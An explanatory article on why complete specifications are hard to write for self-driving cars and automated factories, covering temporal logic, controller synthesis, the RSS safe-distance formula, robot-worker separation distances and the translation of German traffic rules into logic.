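# Why complete machine-readable goals are hard to write for self-driving cars and coordinated factories

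## What a machine-readable goal is and how it can be incomplete

The software that runs self-driving cars and automated production lines picks the next action many times a second without a person approving each choice, so engineers have to state in advance what a good choice is. People can usually work from instructions like "drive safely and efficiently" or "make good parts on time", because a driver already knows what a near miss is and a foreman knows which customer can wait. Software needs a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a system must do, must not do or should prefer. Engineers use it to build the system and later to check it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a survey of open problems from a British research programme, describes writing such requirements for autonomous systems as still more a craft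 than a science.

### Constraints, rankings, scores and assumptions

The goal "drive safely and efficiently" consists of several kinds of statement. In *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) list quantities that a car should keep low, such as travel time and energy use, and hard constraints, such as a maximum acceleration. They also include the rules of the road, which engineers can rank in a priority ordering. Keeping clear of pedestrians might rank above staying in lane, and staying in lane above obeying the speed limit. The ordering determines which rule the car should break when it cannot obey both. Mehdipour and colleagues also report that the field has no consensus on how far automated cars should follow rules of this kind.

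The quantities in a score are usually proxies, which are measurable things that engineers use in place of what they really want. Travel time, for example, is a proxy for efficiency. A factory's goal might combine a score, such as finished parts per hour, with a hard constraint that keeps two robot arms out of the same space and a ranking that puts urgent orders before routine ones.

Every specification also relies on environment assumptions, which are assumptions about the world, such as that the sensors work or that the car in front cannot brake harder than a certain limit. In automated driving, the largest set of these is called the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions for which an automated driving system is designed,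 including limits of place, weather and time of day. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within those conditions. A narrow domain makes the specification easier to write. A car built only for mapped streets in dry weather needs no rules for driving in snow, though under the regulation it must detect that snow has begun and bring itself to a safe stop.

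The same regulation leaves much to be specified before it can be turned into a program. It requires "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances" without giving a number for either. Where it does give numbers, it allows exceptions that it does not fully define. In the absence of specific traffic rules, a vehicle for standing or unrestrained passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s², but exceeding the limit "might be appropriate" in some situations, such as emergencies. An amendment on automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires the car always to keep a safe distance from people and objects. The words "safe distance" do not determine a figure, so the manufacturer has to specify one, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

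### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness requirements. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, such as two machines entering the same space. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as every part getting finished. Most real tasks need both. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical example of a vehicle that has to get from A to B and avoid every obstacle. If the goal included only the safety requirement, a car that stayed parked would satisfy it.

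A recording of a collision proves that a car broke a safety requirement. But no finite recording can prove that a system broke a liveness requirement that has no deadline, because the required event might still happen after the recording ends.

The technical meaning of "safety" differs from its everyday meaning. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" has the form of a safety specification, although changing lanes is acceptable driving. Conversely, Sogokon and colleagues note that industry's safety-critical requirements often include deadlines and things that must eventually happen.

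Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what holds always (□), eventually (◇, meaning now or later), next (X) or until something else (U). Three examples, adapted from these two surveys:

- □ (distance ≥ d_min). At all times, the distance between the car and the obstacle is at least d_min.
- □ (P → ◇Q). Whenever P happens, Q happens then or later.
- □ (pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement)). Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the pavement.

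A formula has an exact meaning, but it may not be the one its writer intended. The pattern □ (P → ◇Q) sets no deadline, so a robot that answers a call after ten years satisfies it. Timed versions of the logic fix this by adding a time interval to the operator. The pedestrian formula, taken literally, also covers a pedestrian who is already well behind the car. The standard meaning of "until" also requires her to reach the pavement eventually, which the car cannot ensure.

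### Two machines and one robot

A small example shows how a specification can be correct in every line and still miss the point. It comes from Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, a survey of controller synthesis, which is the automatic construction of a control program from a specification. Their version has two computer processes and a shared resource. Put two machine tools and one loading robot in their place. Write r₁ when machine 1 sends a request and g₁ when the robot serves it, and likewise r₂ and g₂ for machine 2. The specification has three lines:

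- □ (¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂). The robot never serves both machines at once.
- □ (r₁ → ◇g₁). Every request from machine 1 gets service, then or later.
- □ (r₂ → ◇g₂). The same for machine 2.

One controller satisfies all three by waiting for requests and answering them immediately. If both machines send a request in the same step, it serves machine 1 and then machine 2. Another controller also satisfies all three, but it ignores the requests and alternates between the machines forever. Here are both over six steps.

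| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from | none | 1 | none | 1 and 2 | none | none |
| On-request controller serves | none | 1 | none | 1 | 2 | none |
| Alternating controller serves | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The alternating controller serves exactly one machine per step, so it satisfies the first line. No request waits longer than one step, so it satisfies the other two as well. A synthesis tool could return either controller with a valid proof of correctness. But at steps 0, 1 and 5, the alternating controller sends the robot to a machine with no open request. In a real workshop, the robot could then reach for a part while the cutter is still turning.

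Kress-Gazit and Torfah propose to strengthen the request lines to □ (r₁ ↔ ◇g₁), and expect this to make the on-request controller the more likely result. As written, the new formula cannot be satisfied in the run above. Machine 1 sends no request at step 0, so the double arrow forbids the robot from serving it at that step or any later one. But machine 1 sends a request at step 1, so the robot must serve it. A workable rule has to keep track of open requests. It would forbid the robot from serving a machine before that machine's first request, and from serving it again until it sends a new one. This rule excludes the alternating controller, but it doesn't determine which machine goes first when both send requests at the same time. The original specification didn't either, and the synthesis tool chose machine 1.

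A specification is complete if every system that satisfies it matches the user's intent. The three lines are incomplete because the alternating controller satisfies them but isn't what the user intended. With the added rule, they are complete only if the user doesn't mind machine 1 always winning ties.

Errors are easier to find when a specification requires too much. Suppose the robot may move only while a sensor detects that the area around it is clear. A person could stand there forever, so no controller could guarantee service, and the synthesis tool reports that the specification is impossible to meet. When a specification requires too little, the tool returns a working controller without a warning.

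### Why nobody can prove a specification complete

A proof of correctness checks a system against a written specification, but it cannot check the specification against the designer's unwritten intent. Kress-Gazit and Torfah conclude that completeness has no formal definition because it depends on what the designer had in mind. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the same point about AI-generated code: only the user can judge whether a specification is right, because the intent exists in the user's head. Asking the user to write the intent down in full would not solve the problem, since the result would be another specification, open to the same doubt.

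Lahiri recommends testing a specification on examples to see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. He describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, which required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated tests found that an empty list always satisfies it. Such tests cover only the examples and properties that someone thought to check. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification that accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every incorrect one, although its condition on inputs excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. A program could do anything on those inputs and still have a valid proof that it met the specification. They wrote this case deliberately, so it shows that the error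 is possible, but not how common it is.

Other tools list the decisions that the specification left open. They change one output of the finished controller and check whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification did not require that output. For the on-request controller, such an analysis shows that the priority of machine 1 came from the synthesis procedure, not the specification. This is useful to point out to the user, who still has to decide whether machine 1 should have priority.

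Abeywickrama and colleagues treat incompleteness as a normal property of specifications, since engineers cope with complex systems only by leaving things out. In their account, its effects depend on what the specification is for. A rough specification is an easy way to explore a design and expose ambiguities. If the aim is a proof, roughness can produce false alarms or hide real faults, and they cite an infusion pump whose specification had to become "much more complex" to remove one false alarm. If the aim is synthesis, the omissions can end up in the machine. Their example is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Without further information, the synthesis tool allows for the worst case, in which walls move and strike the robot, and reports that no controller exists. The engineer has to add that walls cannot move, which is easy to forget because no human worker would need to be told.

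### Four kinds of gap

A specification gap is a difference between the text of a specification and what the people behind it meant. Four kinds matter for cars and factories, and they need different fixes.

The plainest kind of incompleteness is a missing rule. The text does not cover a case that its writers would have cared about, as with the robot's visits to machines that had not called. Traffic codes contain many rules whose special cases are not written down. The UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the original side of the road promptly, but "do not cut in", and Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that driving lessons spend much of their time on what such phrases mean in particular situations. A formula that requires only the prompt return omits the rule against cutting in.

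A goal can contain all the necessary rules but rank them wrongly, so that the machine follows the wrong one when two conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated car at a busy market square, where people wander across the road. The safest course is to wait until the road is completely clear. If avoiding risk ranks strictly above making progress, the car may wait until the market closes, whereas a human driver would creep forward. Written road rules conflict in similar ways.

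A false assumption matters because engineers commonly write specifications in the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) explains that under such a specification, a system may do anything once an assumption fails. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example from hardware design, where a specification became achievable once a cancel signal was assumed never to arrive. The resulting system would ignore the signal. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a specification requires the system to grant each request in the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that none is repeated before it is granted. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first ungranted request, the environment must either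 repeat it too early or stop sending requests. Either one breaks an assumption, so the system no longer has to meet its guarantee.

For self-driving cars, the doubtful assumptions are mostly about other people. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. An engineer who turns this rule into a formula must assume something about what the other driver could do, and the car's safety then depends on that assumption.

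In the remaining kind of incomplete goal, the specification uses a proxy, a measure that can improve without the real goal being met. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency, with little connection to what the people affected need. Suppose the factory scores its robot by the number of services performed. Over the six steps in the table, the on-request controller scores three and the alternating controller scores six, the highest score possible. The unwanted visits are the same as before, but the engineer now has to change what the score counts instead of adding a rule to the three-line specification. Reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour as it learns to drive, can also give high scores to behaviour that doesn't meet the goal.

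### Gaps in the text and failures of the machine

A car with a good specification can still do harm if it fails to see a pedestrian or cannot brake in time. The car industry standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies, which are limits of the technology. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as broken hardware. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples from highway driving. An incomplete rule for the distance to the vehicle ahead is an insufficiency of specification, while a radar with too short a range, a slow processor or weak steering is a performance insufficiency. Both kinds cause dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024)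 calls triggering conditions, so a gap can go unnoticed for a long time.

One can usually tell whether a problem lies in the specification or the equipment by imagining the same specification in a car with perfect sensors, brakes and computing power. If the car would still do the wrong thing, the problem is in the specification. The test is less clear when the specification makes assumptions about the equipment itself. If it assumes that the radar detects objects 150 metres away, but the range in heavy rain is 80 metres, engineers could fix either the radar's limit or the false assumption. ISO 21448 is narrower than the idea of a specification gap because it deals only with hazards. It would not cover the car stuck at the market square, which endangers nobody but still isn't doing what its owner meant.

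## Safe distance as a formula, for cars and for factory robots

Like the European rules for automated vehicles, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic gives no figure for a safe distance. It requires only that drivers keep a "sufficient" one. The best-known formula for a safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Factories use a similar formula for the distance between a robot arm and a worker.

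### The following distance, term by term

Suppose the car in front brakes suddenly, while the car behind happens to be accelerating and needs a moment to react. The RSS formula gives the smallest gap at which the two still don't collide. It uses the speed of the rear car (v_r), the speed of the front car (v_f) and four parameters:

- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
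- b is the weakest braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking of the front car.

The minimum gap is then

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake. By then its speed has risen to v_r + a·ρ, and the third term is its stopping distance from that speed. The last term is the stopping distance of the front car. It counts in the follower's favour, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

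Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 s to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance shrinks to 40.3 m and the gap to about 36 m.

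### What the proof establishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. They first show that it is enough to compare where the two cars stop. The front car brakes harder, so once it is slower than the rear car, it stays slower until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end.

The proof covers the whole drive by induction. While the gap is at least d_min, the rear car may drive without restriction. When the gap becomes too short, the car may accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds, then must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This is the proper response in RSS. No collision can happen during it, and it ends in a safe gap or a standstill, where the same argument applies again.

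The argument works equally well for b = 4 and b = 6. It shows that the distance is sufficient if the assumptions hold, but not whether they hold on a particular road. According to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a documentation page for the company's RSS software library, modern cars can brake at 12 m/s². If engineers choose the 36 m gap and the front car brakes that hard, then in the worst case the rear car follows the rule exactly and still hits the stationary car in front at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

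So choosing the parameters means judging what is safe. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time, with both cars at 20 m/s. The last column shows the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Parameters | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example (b = 4 m/s²) | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
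| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 64.8 m | 1,030 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming a high value for the front car's braking covers more real cases but makes the following car extremely defensive. They argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

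Intel's library comes with default values that its documentation calls suggestions. It uses 4 and 8 m/s² for the two braking rates, a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel chose some of the other values by working backwards from the driving it wanted to allow. Two cars side by side in 3 m lanes each have about half a metre to the lane line. If sideways acceleration and sideways braking had equal values, the acceleration would have to stay below 0.1 m/s² for the cars to pass each other, and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. Intel therefore assumed a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and a sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², although cars can physically move sideways much faster than these values allow.

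The proof also holds only when the rear car's assumed braking is weaker than the front car's. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car and still stops behind it. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, plot a case in which a car at 30 m/s is 20 m behind one at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² after one second. Comparing only the stopping points, a gap of 8.3 m would seem to be enough, but even with the 20 m gap the cars collide within two seconds. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover these cases.

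The original proofs were done by hand. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), Roohi, Kaur and colleagues rewrote the basic rules in a strict formal notation and noticed "a couple of problems/inconsistencies". They also knew of no automatic tool that could even express what they wanted to check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used RSS as a case study in formal verification.

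### Responsibility and the other rules

Under RSS, responsibility for a collision falls on any road user who failed to make the proper response. RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will never crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. As Roohi and colleagues summarise it, a car that drives responsibly may still have an accident but will never be blamed for one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

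The first of five rules is not to hit the car in front. The second, against reckless cutting in, has its own formula for sideways distance. The third is that "right of way is given, not taken", so if a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, an approaching car with a green light must still brake for it if it has room to stop. The fifth requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

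The fourth rule, caution where the view is blocked, needs further assumptions. If a car pulling out past a building had to allow for hidden traffic at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS lets it assume a maximum speed for that traffic, which depends on the place and on who has priority. Similarly, a car passing a parked vehicle may assume that a child hidden behind the vehicle won't run into the road. Without some such assumption, cars would have to crawl along every street with parked cars. But children do sometimes run out, and a parameter determines how much the car slows down to allow for this.

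Avoiding responsibility can also differ from avoiding harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed, and it isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A human driver who noticed that the pedestrian was a small child, or was looking at a phone, might slow down anyway, which RSS permits but doesn't require.

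### Recorded driving and traffic flow

Althoff and Lösch concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic, despite the common objection to safe-distance formulas that a long gap in front of a car invites others to cut in. Using recordings of 8,543 vehicles on a boulevard and a highway in the United States, they calculated whether each gap would have been long enough if the car in front had braked fully. With a reaction time of 2 s, representing human drivers, 52% of the gaps on the boulevard and 61% on the highway were too short. With 0.3 s, representing automated cars, the figures fell to 3% and 1%. Right after another vehicle had cut in, the new gap was too short for an automated car in 11% of cases on the boulevard and 14% on the highway, compared with 48% and 79% for a human driver.

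This result doesn't apply to RSS. Althoff and Lösch assumed that all cars brake equally hard and that the rear car doesn't accelerate while it reacts. For two cars at 20 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 s, their formula requires only 20 × 0.3 = 6 m. RSS requires 34 m with the same reaction time and the other values of the first example. Almost all of the difference arises because RSS allows for a rear car with weaker brakes.

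Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, compared RSS with drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network on accident-free driving and fitted a simple formula to what it had learned. The formula gives a following distance of 11 m for two cars at 20 m/s, and they conclude that RSS gives up a significant amount of traffic flow for safety. They also cite Mattas and colleagues, who had found that RSS makes adaptive cruise control safer but can reduce traffic flow. The 11 m figure is weak evidence about safety, because accident-free recordings show how closely people follow when nothing goes wrong and can't show whether 11 m would have been enough in an emergency.

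Drivers vary a lot. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safety-distance rule to 14.3 million data points recorded by Waymo's cars. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others deviated only slightly.

Some researchers use human driving to choose the parameters. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set the follower's braking at 6 m/s² so that RSS would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 72 km/h that is 36 m, about the same as the shorter gap in the worked example. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, fitted the parameters to recorded driving in Los Angeles, and a project in Arizona, IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, is looking for representative values in American data.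 A car with such values should fit in with the traffic around it. But this approach uses normal driving as a proxy for safe driving, so if many drivers follow too closely, the fitted values will reproduce some of that risk.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies which assumptions developers must consider but not their values. For common situations, such as following another car, it lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model must allow for, including how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't prescribe RSS or any other formula. Two manufacturers could both follow the standard even if one assumes the car in front might brake at 6 m/s² and the other assumes 9 m/s², and their cars would keep different distances.

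### The distance between a robot and a worker

Robot arms traditionally work behind fences. If people share the space, one option is to measure how far away they are and stop the arm before anyone can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, defines the protective separation distance for it. As *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) sets out, it is a sum:

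S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first term is how far the person walks at speed v_h while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The second is how far the robot arm moves at speed v_r before it begins to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s, a walking pace.

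Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 s. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s could cover 0.8 m in those 0.5 s. The arm moves 0.1 m before braking and 0.2 m while braking. With 0.1 m for C and 0.1 m for the two position errors together, the safe distance is 1.3 m. Most of it comes from the worker's movement, so stopping the robot faster shortens the distance not only because the arm travels less but also because the worker has less time to approach.

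The RSS formula subtracts a stopping distance for the car in front, but the robot formula has no such term because the worker may be walking straight towards the robot and may not stop. The robot formula also does not account for responsibility, so the arm has to stop in time even if the worker should not have been there.

Published examples can make the distance look smaller than it would be in a factory. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates 0.236 m for the commercial UR10e arm at 5 m/s. This figure leaves out C and the uncertainty about the person's position, since both depend on the sensor. It also combines a stopping time of 0.1 s with a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s in that time would travel 25 cm, so the 5 cm figure can only apply at much lower speeds.

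Increasing the separation distance can greatly reduce production. Suppose the arm in the first example makes one part a minute and has to stop whenever someone is closer than the separation distance. A worker spends 20 minutes of every hour at a bench 1.5 m away. At a separation distance of 1.3 m, the arm can keep working. If the factory installs a sensor that detects hands later, C rises from 0.1 m to 0.4 m and the separation distance to 1.6 m. The arm then has to stop while the worker is at the bench, and it loses 20 parts an hour, a third of its output.

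It loses much less if it can slow down instead, because a slower arm needs less distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the rule as a limit on the arm's speed towards the person at the current distance S. If a_s is the arm's deceleration and C now stands for all the allowances together, solving the equation for the speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s·T_r)² + 2a_s·(S − C)) − a_s·T_r − v_h.

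With a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and allowances of 0.5 m, the arm may still move at 0.91 m/s while the worker is at the bench. If its output depended only on its speed, it would lose about two parts an hour instead of 20. Many factories use something in between. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a typical division of the floor into three zones. The robot operates normally when a person is in the green zone, slows down when someone is in the yellow zone, and stops when someone is in the red zone.

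The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, made the distance formula binding for anyone who claims to meet the standard. The 2011 edition had named speed and separation monitoring without explaining how to implement it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that ISO 10218-2:2025 absorbs ISO/TS 15066 and puts the formula in a normative (mandatory) annex. The company that installs the robot must also tell the user the stopping distances and the number of people the system is designed for. The formula's inputs still depend on the particular robot, sensor and floor plan.

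The standard also allows a robot to touch people if the force and pressure of the contact are limited. Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping a distance will often remain the better choice for fast work. They also expect the new measurement and documentation requirements to raise engineering costs, which could discourage factories from using collaborative robots where they aren't really needed.

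### What the formulas leave out, and how their defenders reply

Both formulas are only safety requirements, so the goal of reaching a destination or finishing parts has to come from another part of the specification.

Each formula also covers only some dangers. The robot formula assumes that a person is walking. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m instead of 0.8 m while the arm in the example reacts and stops, and could reach the arm before it stopped moving. A workpiece that flies out of the gripper can travel further than the separation distance. For cars, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the single-lane proof assumes nothing else enters the scene, which it calls the "no comet" assumption. It adds that the proper response can make the ride uncomfortable and use more fuel, which the safety rule doesn't consider.

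The hardest problem is that the car lacks the true values of the parameters. Koopman and colleagues list things that change how hard a car can brake, such as worn tyres, wet or overheated brakes, slopes and curves. The front car may also have better brakes than it was built with. If the rear car in the first example is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car has reached dry road and can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 238 m. A car that always allowed for this would avoid such a collision, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use it.

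Defenders of RSS reply that the alternatives are worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a company would need to drive about 30 billion test miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. This is a good reason to want a proof as well as test data, but choosing the numbers that go into the proof still requires data about real braking and real pedestrians.

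The RSS team answered the concern about traffic flow in *Vision Zero* (2019), saying that the rules should allow agile driving because overly defensive cars would block traffic. They also generalised the braking pattern behind the safe distance and proposed a version that assists human drivers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the adjustable parameters as a strength. It argues that people already assume the car in front won't brake like a race car, and that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* offers the model as a starting point for debate among industry, regulators and the public. The parameters make that debate easier, because people can disagree about 6 or 8 m/s² more precisely than about "reasonable care". Research on the model continues with *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive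 Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), which applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

To handle unknown road conditions, Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intel, propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller domains, each with its own limits on friction, slope and braking. The car would keep a short gap on a flat, dry road and a much longer one on an icy hill. A proof could then hold within each small domain, but the car would still have to recognise which domain it was in.

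## Translating German traffic law into logic

RSS turns a general duty of care into formulas. Other researchers translate the traffic code itself, one rule at a time. Much of this work deals with the German code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO). UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues point out in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023) that lawyers cannot evaluate every test drive, so a program has to do it.

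### The safe-distance rule, from statute to formula

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated StVO rules for dual carriageways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for motorways. Both translated the safe-distance rule, and the motorway version has an exception for when another vehicle cuts in.

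Section 4(1) of the StVO requires a driver, "as a rule", to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. To translate this rule into logic, Maierhofer and colleagues read it together with the Vienna Convention. For other rules, they also used court decisions and a legal commentary.

They then wrote the rule in exact prose, which a lawyer can check without knowing logic. In their version, the car must keep a distance that prevents a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must restore the distance within a fixed time after the cut-in begins. The sentence in the statute doesn't mention cutting in, but its words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and the translators added this one. Esterle and colleagues use a fixed pattern at this stage, □ (premise → conclusion).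 They look for the exceptions to a rule and add to the premise the condition that none applies.

Next, the prose has to become conditions that a computer can evaluate from positions and speeds. Logicians call these predicates. The rule needs four:

- Same lane: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- In front: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- Cut-in: the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the car's, and points towards the car's lane.
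- Safe distance: the gap is larger than the RSS distance without the acceleration during the reaction time.

For the last condition, Maierhofer and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.3 s and a maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle in front. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap must exceed 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 m. The German rule of thumb, a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, would give 54 m.

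The complete formula is

□ (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] (cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in) → safe distance).

The formula uses metric temporal logic, a timed version of temporal logic that can also refer to the past. O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous moment. The formula therefore requires a safe distance to any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds.

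Suppose a van starts to move into the car's lane 8 m ahead of it, with both travelling at 30 m/s. The formula requires nothing for the first three seconds, but after that the gap must be larger than 11.1 m, so the car must have dropped back by a little over 3 m.

The formula also has consequences that a lawyer reading the prose might not expect. The three seconds start when the van first enters the lane, so a van that takes three seconds to move across uses up the car's whole allowance. If the van straightens up halfway and then turns in again, a new cut-in begins and the car gets another three seconds. During that time the car could accelerate towards the van without breaking this rule.

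Esterle and colleagues include no such exception. Their premise for this rule is "always", so a driver breaks the rule as soon as someone else moves into the gap.

### What the law leaves open

The StVO doesn't specify the three seconds, the reaction time or the braking rates, so the researchers had to choose them. They made similar choices for many other rules. The table includes one such choice from *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, in which Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the motorway work to junctions.

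| Concept in the law | Condition in the formula | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | 10 km/h faster | Court ruling about trucks |
| Dense traffic | At least 8 vehicles within 20 m | Chosen for the dual-carriageway rules |
| Congestion | At least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Chosen for the motorway rules |
| Stopping at a stop sign | At most 0.1 m/s for 3 s, less than 1 m before the line | Chosen for the junction rules |

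Courts have settled the meaning of some vague words. The StVO doesn't define overtaking, but according to Esterle and colleagues, German judges count simply passing a vehicle as overtaking it. Many other words are still unsettled. Westhofen and colleagues, working with a carmaker and a law firm, translated 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. They needed more than 600 terms and could not fully define almost 60 of them. About half of those were vague legal concepts. Because the rules share these terms, only 62% of the translations were complete.

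Even a plain word can mean different things to people on the same project. A lawyer may count a rail vehicle as a vehicle, while the engineer has trained the car's detector only on road vehicles. Westhofen and colleagues use the term "congruence problem" for the task of making the legal and technical readings agree, and they don't expect a perfect match for traffic rules.

Exceptions for danger are hard to translate because nobody can list every danger in advance. The motorway rules forbid braking abruptly without a reason, and Maierhofer and colleagues recognise only vehicles ahead in the same lane as reasons. If there are none, any braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as unnecessary, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty motorway breaks the rule. The published definition also mistakenly defines unnecessary braking as "the car is slowing down → (conditions)". An implication with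 a false premise is true, so every car that isn't slowing down counts as braking unnecessarily. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes this. The software that tested the rule cannot have used the printed version, because 95% of drivers passed.

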